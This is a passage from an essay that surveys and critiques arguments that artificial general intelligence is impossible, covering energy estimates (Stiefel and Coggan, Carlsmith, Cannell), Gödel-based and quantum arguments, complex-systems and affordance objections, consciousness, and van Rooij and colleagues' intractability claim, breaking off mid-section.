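To measure the efficiency gap between brains and chips, they used the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a whole mouse brain in biological detail. One simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times as many, so they scaled the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They put the ratio of that to the brain's own power, which they take to be 12 watts, at 9 × 10⁸. They then multiplied by 30,000 because a machine that kept pace with a real brain would need that much more hardware. By this estimate, a brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a chip.

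That ratio is the f in what they call the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence:

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one brain. G is the number of human brains the machine has to compete with, and s is how many times over it has to beat them. They set G at 8 billion, the population of the world, because people solve problems in groups. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. This gives

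12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts,

or about 2% of the sun's entire output. If the machine only has to beat one person, G is 1 and the answer is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. The United States could generate 1.2 × 10¹² watts in February 2022, so the single-brain machine would need about 800 times that.

The calculation contains an error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed figure. Correcting it lowers f to 6.75 × 10¹² and the estimate for a single brain to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still 200 times US capacity, so the argument against AGI does not depend on the error.

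Their assumptions matter much more. A preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, set G at 8 million, on the assumption that about 1% of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing it. It also made the simulation's slowdown ten times too large. Its main estimate was 7.78 × 10²² watts, a hundredth of the published one. Its lower-energy case assumed that a machine could reproduce what neurons do without reproducing their biology, and that this would cut energy use by a factor of 1,000.

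The published paper mentions the same saving but leaves it out of the calculation, on the grounds that it would reduce the problem without solving it. The paper's own numbers make that doubtful. With the saving included and the division corrected, the single-brain machine needs 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. A machine that only matches one person (s = 1) needs about 80 gigawatts. That would be an absurd amount of power for one mind, but the country could supply it.

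### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

The comparison with the ox counts against Stiefel and Coggan's argument. A car can pull a cart without simulating an ox's muscles. If an engineer had estimated a car's fuel consumption from the energy a computer would need to simulate every muscle fibre of an ox, cars would have seemed impossible too.

The Blue Brain simulation tracked molecules and cells in detail because scientists wanted to study them. The rest of the brain, however, responds only to the signals a neuron sends out. Joe Carlsmith based his estimate of the brain's computation on this point, in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. According to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a process inside a neuron matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the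 signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model of a neuron can therefore leave out any biological detail, as long as it still turns the same inputs into the same outputs.

Carlsmith's main calculation starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Neurons fire on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He thinks that learning probably fits within this range too, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

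The Blue Brain computer ran at about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it kept that up for eight hours, it performed about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. Carlsmith's central estimate works out at 10⁴, which is about 400 million times lower. Most of Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency gap therefore comes from arithmetic that a machine doing the brain's job might never need. Much of the rest comes from old or unsuitable hardware. The Blue Brain computer performed about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, while Frontier, a supercomputer that their paper describes, performed 8 × 10¹⁰.

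Carlsmith also checked his range against image-recognition networks, which need about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If this is the work of 1% of the visual cortex, and fully human vision would take 100 times as much computation, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He admits that both assumptions are "very made-up". He also calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second before it reached Landauer's limit. The brain may not work by operations of that kind, but Dettmers's figure would still require it to run close to the physical limit of efficiency.

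Stiefel and Coggan reasonably answer that nobody has proved the biological details can be left out. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but when he wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He found that experts tended either to start with simple models and ask for evidence that more detail was necessary, or to start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it could be left out.

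Published estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain vary enormously with the level of detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated a range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for modelling groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for modelling single molecules. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. These estimates are all for copying a brain, whereas AGI only has to match its abilities.

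### One brain on today's chips

With Carlsmith's figures, the equation's single-brain case reduces to division. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, suggests 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for current AI hardware, after allowing for memory access, cooling and idle time. The table uses that figure and an electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Computation needed to match one brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
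|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10 watts | 0.2 cents |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 1 kilowatt | 20 cents |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 100 kilowatts | $20 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Dettmers in 2015) | 1 gigawatt | $200,000 |

The central estimate is about the power of a microwave oven. Tripling it, as Stiefel and Coggan do for a machine that outdoes a person, gives the power of a fast electric kettle. Nvidia's specifications give a similar result. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips has a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 7 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit. At 20% utilisation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 3 kilowatts in 16-bit arithmetic and 700 watts in 8-bit.

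Even at the high end of Carlsmith's range, an hour of electricity would cost about as much as a modest hourly wage. The chips would cost more than the electricity. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared several kinds of hardware doing the same work and found that chips worth $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand used only $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year. Power becomes a serious obstacle only at Dettmers's figure, because each artificial worker would need its own power station.

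Stiefel and Coggan's other case, in which the machine has to outdo all of humanity, holds up better. At 1 kilowatt per brain, outdoing 8 billion people by a factor of three takes 2.4 × 10¹³ watts, slightly more than all the power the world now uses. But the usual definitions of AGI only require it to match one person, and 8 billion brains spend much of their activity on sleeping, moving bodies and repeating one another's work.

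Carlsmith's estimate removes one reason for thinking AGI impossible, but it does not mean that anyone knows how to build such a machine. He stresses that the machine would also need enough memory and memory bandwidth and the right software, and that training the software could take far more computation than running it. He is careful to say that his estimate does not show AGI will come soon.

### Whether the brain is already near the physical limit

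Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* makes a more careful case. He roughly agrees with Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computation the brain does, and he thinks the brain already uses close to the least energy any device could use for that much computation.

He begins with the wiring. Cannell allows about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a reliable bit, some 35 times Landauer's limit. He treats a wire as a chain of segments a nanometre long, and charges that much energy for every segment a bit passes through. The result, about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, is close to what wires on real chips use. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying about 10 bits a second. Its signals therefore need at least

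10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

Cannell next treats each signal at a synapse as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Because the electric charges involved are noisy, he calculates that each multiplication takes about 100,000 of them, and that the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. By his count the brain actually uses about 10 watts, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum for a machine of its size and design.

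Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons work about a million times more slowly than the circuits on a chip, but a brain running a thousand times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts of heat in the same small space. He concludes that AGI will become feasible only when chips have little room left to improve.

Cannell's minimum energy for wires is not a law of physics. He puts it at 10 femtojoules per millimetre at 0.1 volts, but the standard formula for charging a wire, using the capacitance of ordinary chip wiring, gives 1. Optical links and circuits that recover their charge could in principle use even less energy, although he considers them impractical over short distances.

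His assumption of 8-bit synapses also makes the brain look more efficient. The number of charges needed grows with the square of the number of levels a synapse has to distinguish, so an 8-bit synapse, with 256 levels, needs about 65,000 charges, while a 4-bit synapse, with 16 levels, needs 256. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones account for most of the energy use. The 8-bit assumption explains much of why others have reached such different results. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. Cannell's ideal synapse would itself use several hundred thousand times the energy of random heat, so he counts as unavoidable much of what Laughlin counted as excess.

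The comparison with chips depends on how much computing the brain does. If it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible chips of the present kind would get nearly 100 times that. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the two are about equal. Neither comparison accounts for the possibility that a better method would need fewer operations. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and Cannell grants that the brain is bad at tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

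Even if he is entirely right, his argument limits how far machines could surpass brains but gives little reason to doubt that they could equal them. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the food a body can eat, while a data centre can draw 100 megawatts. Machines could match brains while using more energy, much as aeroplanes fly but use more energy than birds. Cannell estimated that about 1,000 GPUs from 2021 could run 1,000 brain-sized minds on 1 kilowatt each or less, and that the world could power billions of them.

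That estimate depends on how many copies run together. A brain-sized model would have to store about 10¹⁵ bits, which would fill the fast memory of about 400 Rubin chips. Cannell calculates that reading all of it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Many copies running together can share that power, so each would use about as much as a household appliance.

### Measuring brains and machines

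Sharma estimates that the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware, assuming the brain does between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the brain's FLOP/s were at the bottom of Carlsmith's wider range, today's hardware would already be about twice as efficient as the brain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that a fifty-fold gap would take about 12 years to close, so AGI by 2030 would probably be less efficient than a brain by this measure.

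It may not be a very good measure. Coggan returned to the subject in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the Erasi result but acknowledges that nobody may know the brain's true efficiency until scientists define a "BioFlop", a unit of biological computation. The equation needs that number for f. The simulation behind the original estimate won't supply a better one because the Blue Brain Project has disbanded.

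Another approach is to measure what a system achieves with its energy. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures: the bits a system learns about its surroundings per joule, and the control it gains over them per joule. They insist that any comparison must state which energy it counts. For a brain, that could be the brain's 20 watts or the whole body's 100, and for an AI system, the energy used by the chip or by the entire data centre.

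The simplest comparison is on a task that both people and machines do. Yang and Armour measured the energy that 86 AI models used on several tests, including AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Among models scoring above 80%, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Contestants get three hours for 15 questions, and a 20-watt brain uses 4 watt-hours in the 12 minutes available for each. The most efficient models therefore used less energy than a contestant's brain, and the least efficient used about 12 times as much. Including cooling and the rest of the data centre would multiply the chips' energy by about 1.7, based on Google's figures, and the most efficient models would still use less than the brain.

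If chips were 6.75 × 10¹² times less efficient than brains, one answer would have taken about 16 terawatt-hours, or 4% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2024. Stiefel and Coggan would reply that success in a limited domain such as a mathematics test does not count as human intelligence. But they offered f as a general figure for chips running AI, and on this task it is wrong by about twelve orders of magnitude. The models also used the kind of simplified neuron that was supposed to be inadequate.

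Figures for other tasks are similar in size. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that a response to a hard problem used an average of 4,625 joules on Nvidia's B200 chips, about as much energy as a brain uses in four minutes. An ordinary conversational reply used a twenty-fifth of that, or about nine seconds of a brain's energy use.

The brain keeps a large advantage in learning. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly 14,000 times less. However, the brain starts with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the energy used in that process isn't counted. A model also needs to be trained only once. Divided among 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is 500 watt-hours each, about what one brain uses in a day.

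## The case that minds are not the kind of thing computers can reproduce

Another group of sceptics thinks that running a program is the wrong kind of process to produce a mind, however fast it runs. Faster chips and cheaper electricity, which would remove the obstacles that Dettmers, Stiefel and Coggan describe, would not answer this objection. These sceptics draw on mathematical logic, the physics of complex systems, biology and the philosophy of consciousness.

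### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem in logic shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989 and later developed other versions of it.

Kurt Gödel proved the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every step. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true if and only if F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That amounts to a proof that G is false, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent (free of contradictions), it contains no proof of G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't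 help, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

Lucas and Penrose argue roughly as follows:

1. If a computer could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning, everything the mathematician can prove would follow from some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it contains no proof of its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something F cannot. Since F could be any system, no computer can reproduce the mathematician's reasoning.

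The two sides disagree about premise 3. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas describing formulae that have no proof in the system "but which we can see to be true". But Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove that conditional statement too, so the human has no advantage yet. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and here F is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. Nobody has such a description or knows that human reasoning is consistent. Good mathematicians have missed contradictions in much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years working out axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they were inconsistent.

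Alan Turing had answered the argument in 1948, thirteen years before Lucas published it. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), he wrote that the argument depends on the condition that the machine makes no errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them can announce that G is true, just as a person can. Its announcements need not form a consistent system, and if they don't, Gödel's theorem does not limit them.

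Penrose later offered a version meant to avoid this difficulty. Suppose a mathematician is F and knows it. Mathematicians trust their own reasoning, so this one must also trust F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true. F′ cannot prove it, yet the mathematician has worked out that it is true, so the mathematician is not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the fault lies in the assumption of trust, because a reasoner who is certain that all its own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. *Integral Biomathics* describes a related rebuttal, which attributes the paradoxes to ambiguities in the claims about human abilities.

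In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, compares arguments of this kind with a proof that everyone accepts. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Rapaport says that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no argument to that effect has won general acceptance.

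### Quantum states in the brain

If Penrose is right, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Quantum computing wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly. Penrose therefore suggested that quantum states collapse according to an undiscovered law that no program can simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

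The proposal requires quantum states to last long enough to affect thought. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once, but only while its surroundings carry no trace of which state it is in. Losing a superposition in this way is called decoherence, and in 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly it would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million charged atoms cross its outer membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million atoms in two places at once. A collision with any one of them would leave a trace of which side it was on, so the superposition would last only about a millionth as long as it would for one atom. Tegmark estimated that it would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron and about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. Neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even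 the microtubule's superposition would be at least ten billion times too brief to affect them.

Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition. They recalculated the decoherence time for microtubules as 10 to 100 microseconds, and thought that unusually ordered water around the tubes might extend it to a tenth of a second. That would be long enough, but the estimate depends on several favourable assumptions all being true.

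Tegmark's calculation makes Penrose's mechanism unlikely, but it doesn't address the argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument were sound, the brain would have to contain some other uncomputable process, and physicists would have a reason to look for it. If brains instead used a known kind of quantum computing, AGI might need a quantum computer.

### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, also claim a mathematical reason why AGI is impossible, but a different one. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In outline, their argument is:

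1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers need an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system, a human being living in a natural and social environment, is a complex system.
3. No mathematics can model a complex system adequately.
4. So engineers cannot build such a machine.

In the technical sense used here, the parts and boundaries of a "complex" system change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and tiny initial differences can become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are examples. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a working machine, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

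Most of the weight falls on premise 3, that no mathematics is adequate. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, support it with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so across all possible gamblers who start with $100, the mean after 20 rounds is

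100 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ $265.

But a typical gambler wins ten rounds and loses ten, and ends with

100 × 1.5¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ $35.

A machine learning program reduces its errors on a sample of past data, and the usual guarantee that it will also do well on new data holds only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think no sample of human behaviour can ever be adequate, because people keep doing new things in new circumstances.

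The gambling example is awkward for them, because anyone can model that gamble perfectly with a line or two of code. They admit that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But if a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, non-ergodicity alone can't put the brain beyond mathematics. And a program with no guarantee of doing well on new data may still do well.

### Rapaport's reply

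Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's premise 3 could mean either that mathematicians currently have no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith explicitly claim the latter, and compare it with the impossibility of solving the halting problem. They offer no proof, however, whereas Turing proved his result. They point out that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such a method would require. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

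Rapaport also rejects premise 1. A self-driving car needs to be at least as safe as a human driver, and human drivers have no complete model of traffic. Every model leaves things out, and a mind with a complete model would have too much detail to act on. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never demanded perfection. They say we have no idea how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so we can't emulate it even approximately. That is a fair correction, but it makes their argument depend more on premise 1. The anonymous *Your Book Review* (2023) remarks that people build complex systems they don't understand all the time. Large language models are a good example, since nobody wrote down equations for conversation before training them.

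In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) offers what may be the best reply to premise 1. He distinguishes copying one particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Meteorologists cannot build a model that predicts to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, copying a particular person's brain might require a model nobody can obtain, but an AGI only needs human-level intelligence and does not have to resemble any existing person.

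Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that a machine must at least be complex in their sense to be intelligent. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. A neural network's parameters keep changing as it learns, and its final state depends on its initial state, so the process is itself non-ergodic. He also questions how well humans cope with complex systems. Few people cope well with a hurricane or a stock market crash, and our best tools for hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Landgrebe and Smith had themselves compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast in *Why machines do not understand* (2023).

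In their newest paper, Landgrebe and Smith add a testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose contents are absent from their training data. They have good grounds for distrusting older tests. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in February 2026, partly because several companies' models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, though some of those flaws made models look worse because the tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models score measurably, if more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction.

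### Finding new uses for things

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence largely as the ability to handle new situations. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turn the same idea into an argument about algorithms. They use the word "affordance" for something in the surroundings that helps or hinders an agent in reaching its goals, as a step affords climbing. Their argument is:

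1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances, including new uses for familiar objects.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only work with properties and relations that its designers have defined in advance, openly or by implication.
4. So algorithms cannot find new affordances, and no algorithm can be an AGI.

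Their main example is an engine block. Its makers intend it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts with its corners. Nobody can infer from its use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts.

They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only the engine block. The robot might bump into the block by chance and register that it is hard and sharp. But it cannot tell that this matters and that the block's sliding to the left does not. If the task takes several such discoveries, the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, so it cannot improve step by step. The authors call its search "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

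Critics should object to premise 3, which concerns what algorithms can work with. It fits the planning programs that Roli and colleagues describe, which choose from a list of actions that a programmer has typed in. It fits neural networks less well, since nobody lists the concepts they acquire. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the training data and the measure of success still fix the network's concepts implicitly, and that a program's surprising moves, in chess for instance, still follow from its rules.

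But once "defined in advance" covers everything a program could work out from its rules and data, it no longer limits the program very much. Suppose a programmer writes a simulation of solid objects colliding, with no mention of tools or food. A program that tries things out in the simulation could discover that coconuts break on engine blocks. Roli and colleagues would say that this use was already implicit in the simulated physics, but every use a person has ever found was implicit in the real physics in the same sense. Being unable to list every use in advance doesn't prevent a program from finding each one when it comes up, just as a short program can keep generating new English sentences even though no finite list contains them all.

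The difficulty with the robot is also about how long a search takes, which is separate from whether an algorithm can succeed at all. A separate theorem about intractability concerns whether learning a human-like mind would take impossibly long.

### Goals of one's own

The argument about affordances rests on a claim about wanting. An organism must continually rebuild itself from its surroundings or die. Roli and colleagues think this is why things matter to it. They argue that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it cannot tell what is relevant.

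In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) bases his later case on three differences between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms make themselves and so have their own goals, while algorithms get their goals from programmers. Second, engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, a division organisms lack. Third, organisms live in a "large world" of scarce, ambiguous and misleading information, while algorithms live in a "small world" where everything is defined. Jaeger concludes that present methods are extremely unlikely to produce AGI and that, if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biology laboratory. Roli and colleagues likewise allow for robots built from living cells.

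Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with nothing coming from the "historicity of internal organization". A reply in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion of their paper, takes that phrase to mean memory and points out that a language model has plenty. Its parameters preserve the effects of training, and it can refer back to everything earlier in the conversation. Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, since they have in mind a body that keeps itself in existence. But the reply is right that two language models with different training will answer the same question differently, so the input alone doesn't determine the output.

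The biologists and the AI companies also mean different things by general intelligence. Roli and colleagues use a definition that includes setting one's own goals. A system that did every office job perfectly, but only when asked, would not meet this definition, though it would be an AGI if the standard were doing the full range of human mental work. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. He and his co-authors also raise what they call a "quite serious" objection to their own argument, that experiments may be unable to distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their account explains living things better. That may be true, but their account doesn't give employers or forecasters a task at which the imitation would fail.

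### Consciousness and biology

In his best-known argument, from 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to put together answers that a native speaker might have given, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols, which he held is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding. He thought brains produce minds through their particular biology.

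The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness, meaning the experience of things such as pain or the taste of coffee, depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but would become more plausible if AI became more like brains or living things.

To get from these views to a conclusion about AGI takes an extra step:

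1. Consciousness depends on features of living things, and computation alone does not supply them.
2. A digital computer running a program does not have those features.
3. So the program is not conscious.
4. General intelligence requires consciousness.
5. So the program does not have general intelligence.

Many philosophers reject premise 1. They think what matters is how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that sent exactly the same signals, you would go on talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say at what point your experience would stop. A defender of the biological view can answer that no chip could do everything a living cell does. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so this dispute will probably last.

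For AGI, the more important disagreement is over premise 4, that intelligence requires consciousness. Searle's room is a reason to doubt this premise, because his argument that the room understands nothing only works if its answers are as good as a native speaker's. A machine that performed this well could draft contracts, diagnose illnesses and prove theorems without experiencing anything, and it would still meet most definitions of AGI. For some activities, the distinction between imitating and doing hardly applies. Rapaport's example is a computer that writes music in the style of Bach, which has really written music even if the music is bad.

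If intelligence needs consciousness only by definition, a machine could do everyone's job without being an AGI. But if consciousness does something useful in the brain that no program can do another way, digital computers should keep failing at some mental tasks however much developers improve them, and AGI would have to wait for machines made of living tissue or something similar. If a digital computer did manage the full range of human mental work, either it would be conscious or intelligence would not need consciousness.

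### Physical, computable and affordable

These sceptics can accept that minds are physical and still deny that computers can reproduce them. Penrose calls for new physics, and Searle wrote that our bodies and brains are machines. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, and Jaeger insists that there is nothing unscientific about the agency of living things. Critics nonetheless sometimes accuse such sceptics of vitalism.

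The mind is physical if matter, following physical laws, does everything a mind does, and *computable* if some program, given unlimited time and memory, would respond as a person would. Being physical doesn't imply being computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are provably too many functions on the whole numbers to number in this way, so most functions have no program, and a physical process might follow one of those.

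Most physicists doubt that it does. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and the brain is such a system, the mind is computable. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this is a conjecture. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world. But a person also follows only one path, and a machine that did as well as one person would be an AGI.

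They are more convincing when they point out that nobody could set up the simulation, which would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and of everything around them that affects the brain. An ordinary computer would also run out of memory almost at once, because storing the exact quantum state of n two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A mind can therefore be computable in principle but not on affordable hardware.

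How much of this computation is necessary depends on how much physical detail matters to thinking. Carlsmith's far lower estimate assumes that only the signals between neurons matter. If the exact quantum state of every particle mattered, the computation would never be feasible. Landgrebe and Smith's figure of 10²⁶ particles is a strong objection to simulating a brain atom by atom, but it has little bearing on a machine that works at the level of signals, or one that doesn't imitate a brain at all.

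A machine might also match people at tasks even if their minds are not computable, because it only has to produce work as good as theirs. If Penrose is right about mathematical insight, a computer could still find the same proofs. A program that tries every possible string of symbols in order will eventually find any proof that a mathematician can write out in a formal system. For a proof of substantial length, however, this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

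## The case that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

Developers use examples of human behaviour to guide their search for an intelligent program, since nobody expects to find one by trying every string of symbols. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that finding a program that behaves as people do is intractable even with such data. Unlike Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, and therefore that such a program exists. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

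### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, going from n = 10 to n = 100 raises the work from a thousand steps to a million. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same change raises the work from about a thousand steps to about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A method counts as fast, or tractable, if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

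A standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. It can be pictured as n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition, if there is one. Anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, but there are 2ⁿ settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list.

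NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. SAT is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but this belief, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

### The problem called AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour that a person might show in it. The examples are drawn from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s.

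AI-by-Learning is the problem of finding, from samples of D, a program A no longer than some limit K such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. The fraction is the score for guessing at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose there are 256 possible behaviours, people might show four of them, and n is 100. Guessing scores 4/256, or 1.5625%. If d is 2, the margin is 1/10,000, and a score of 1.5725% is enough. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

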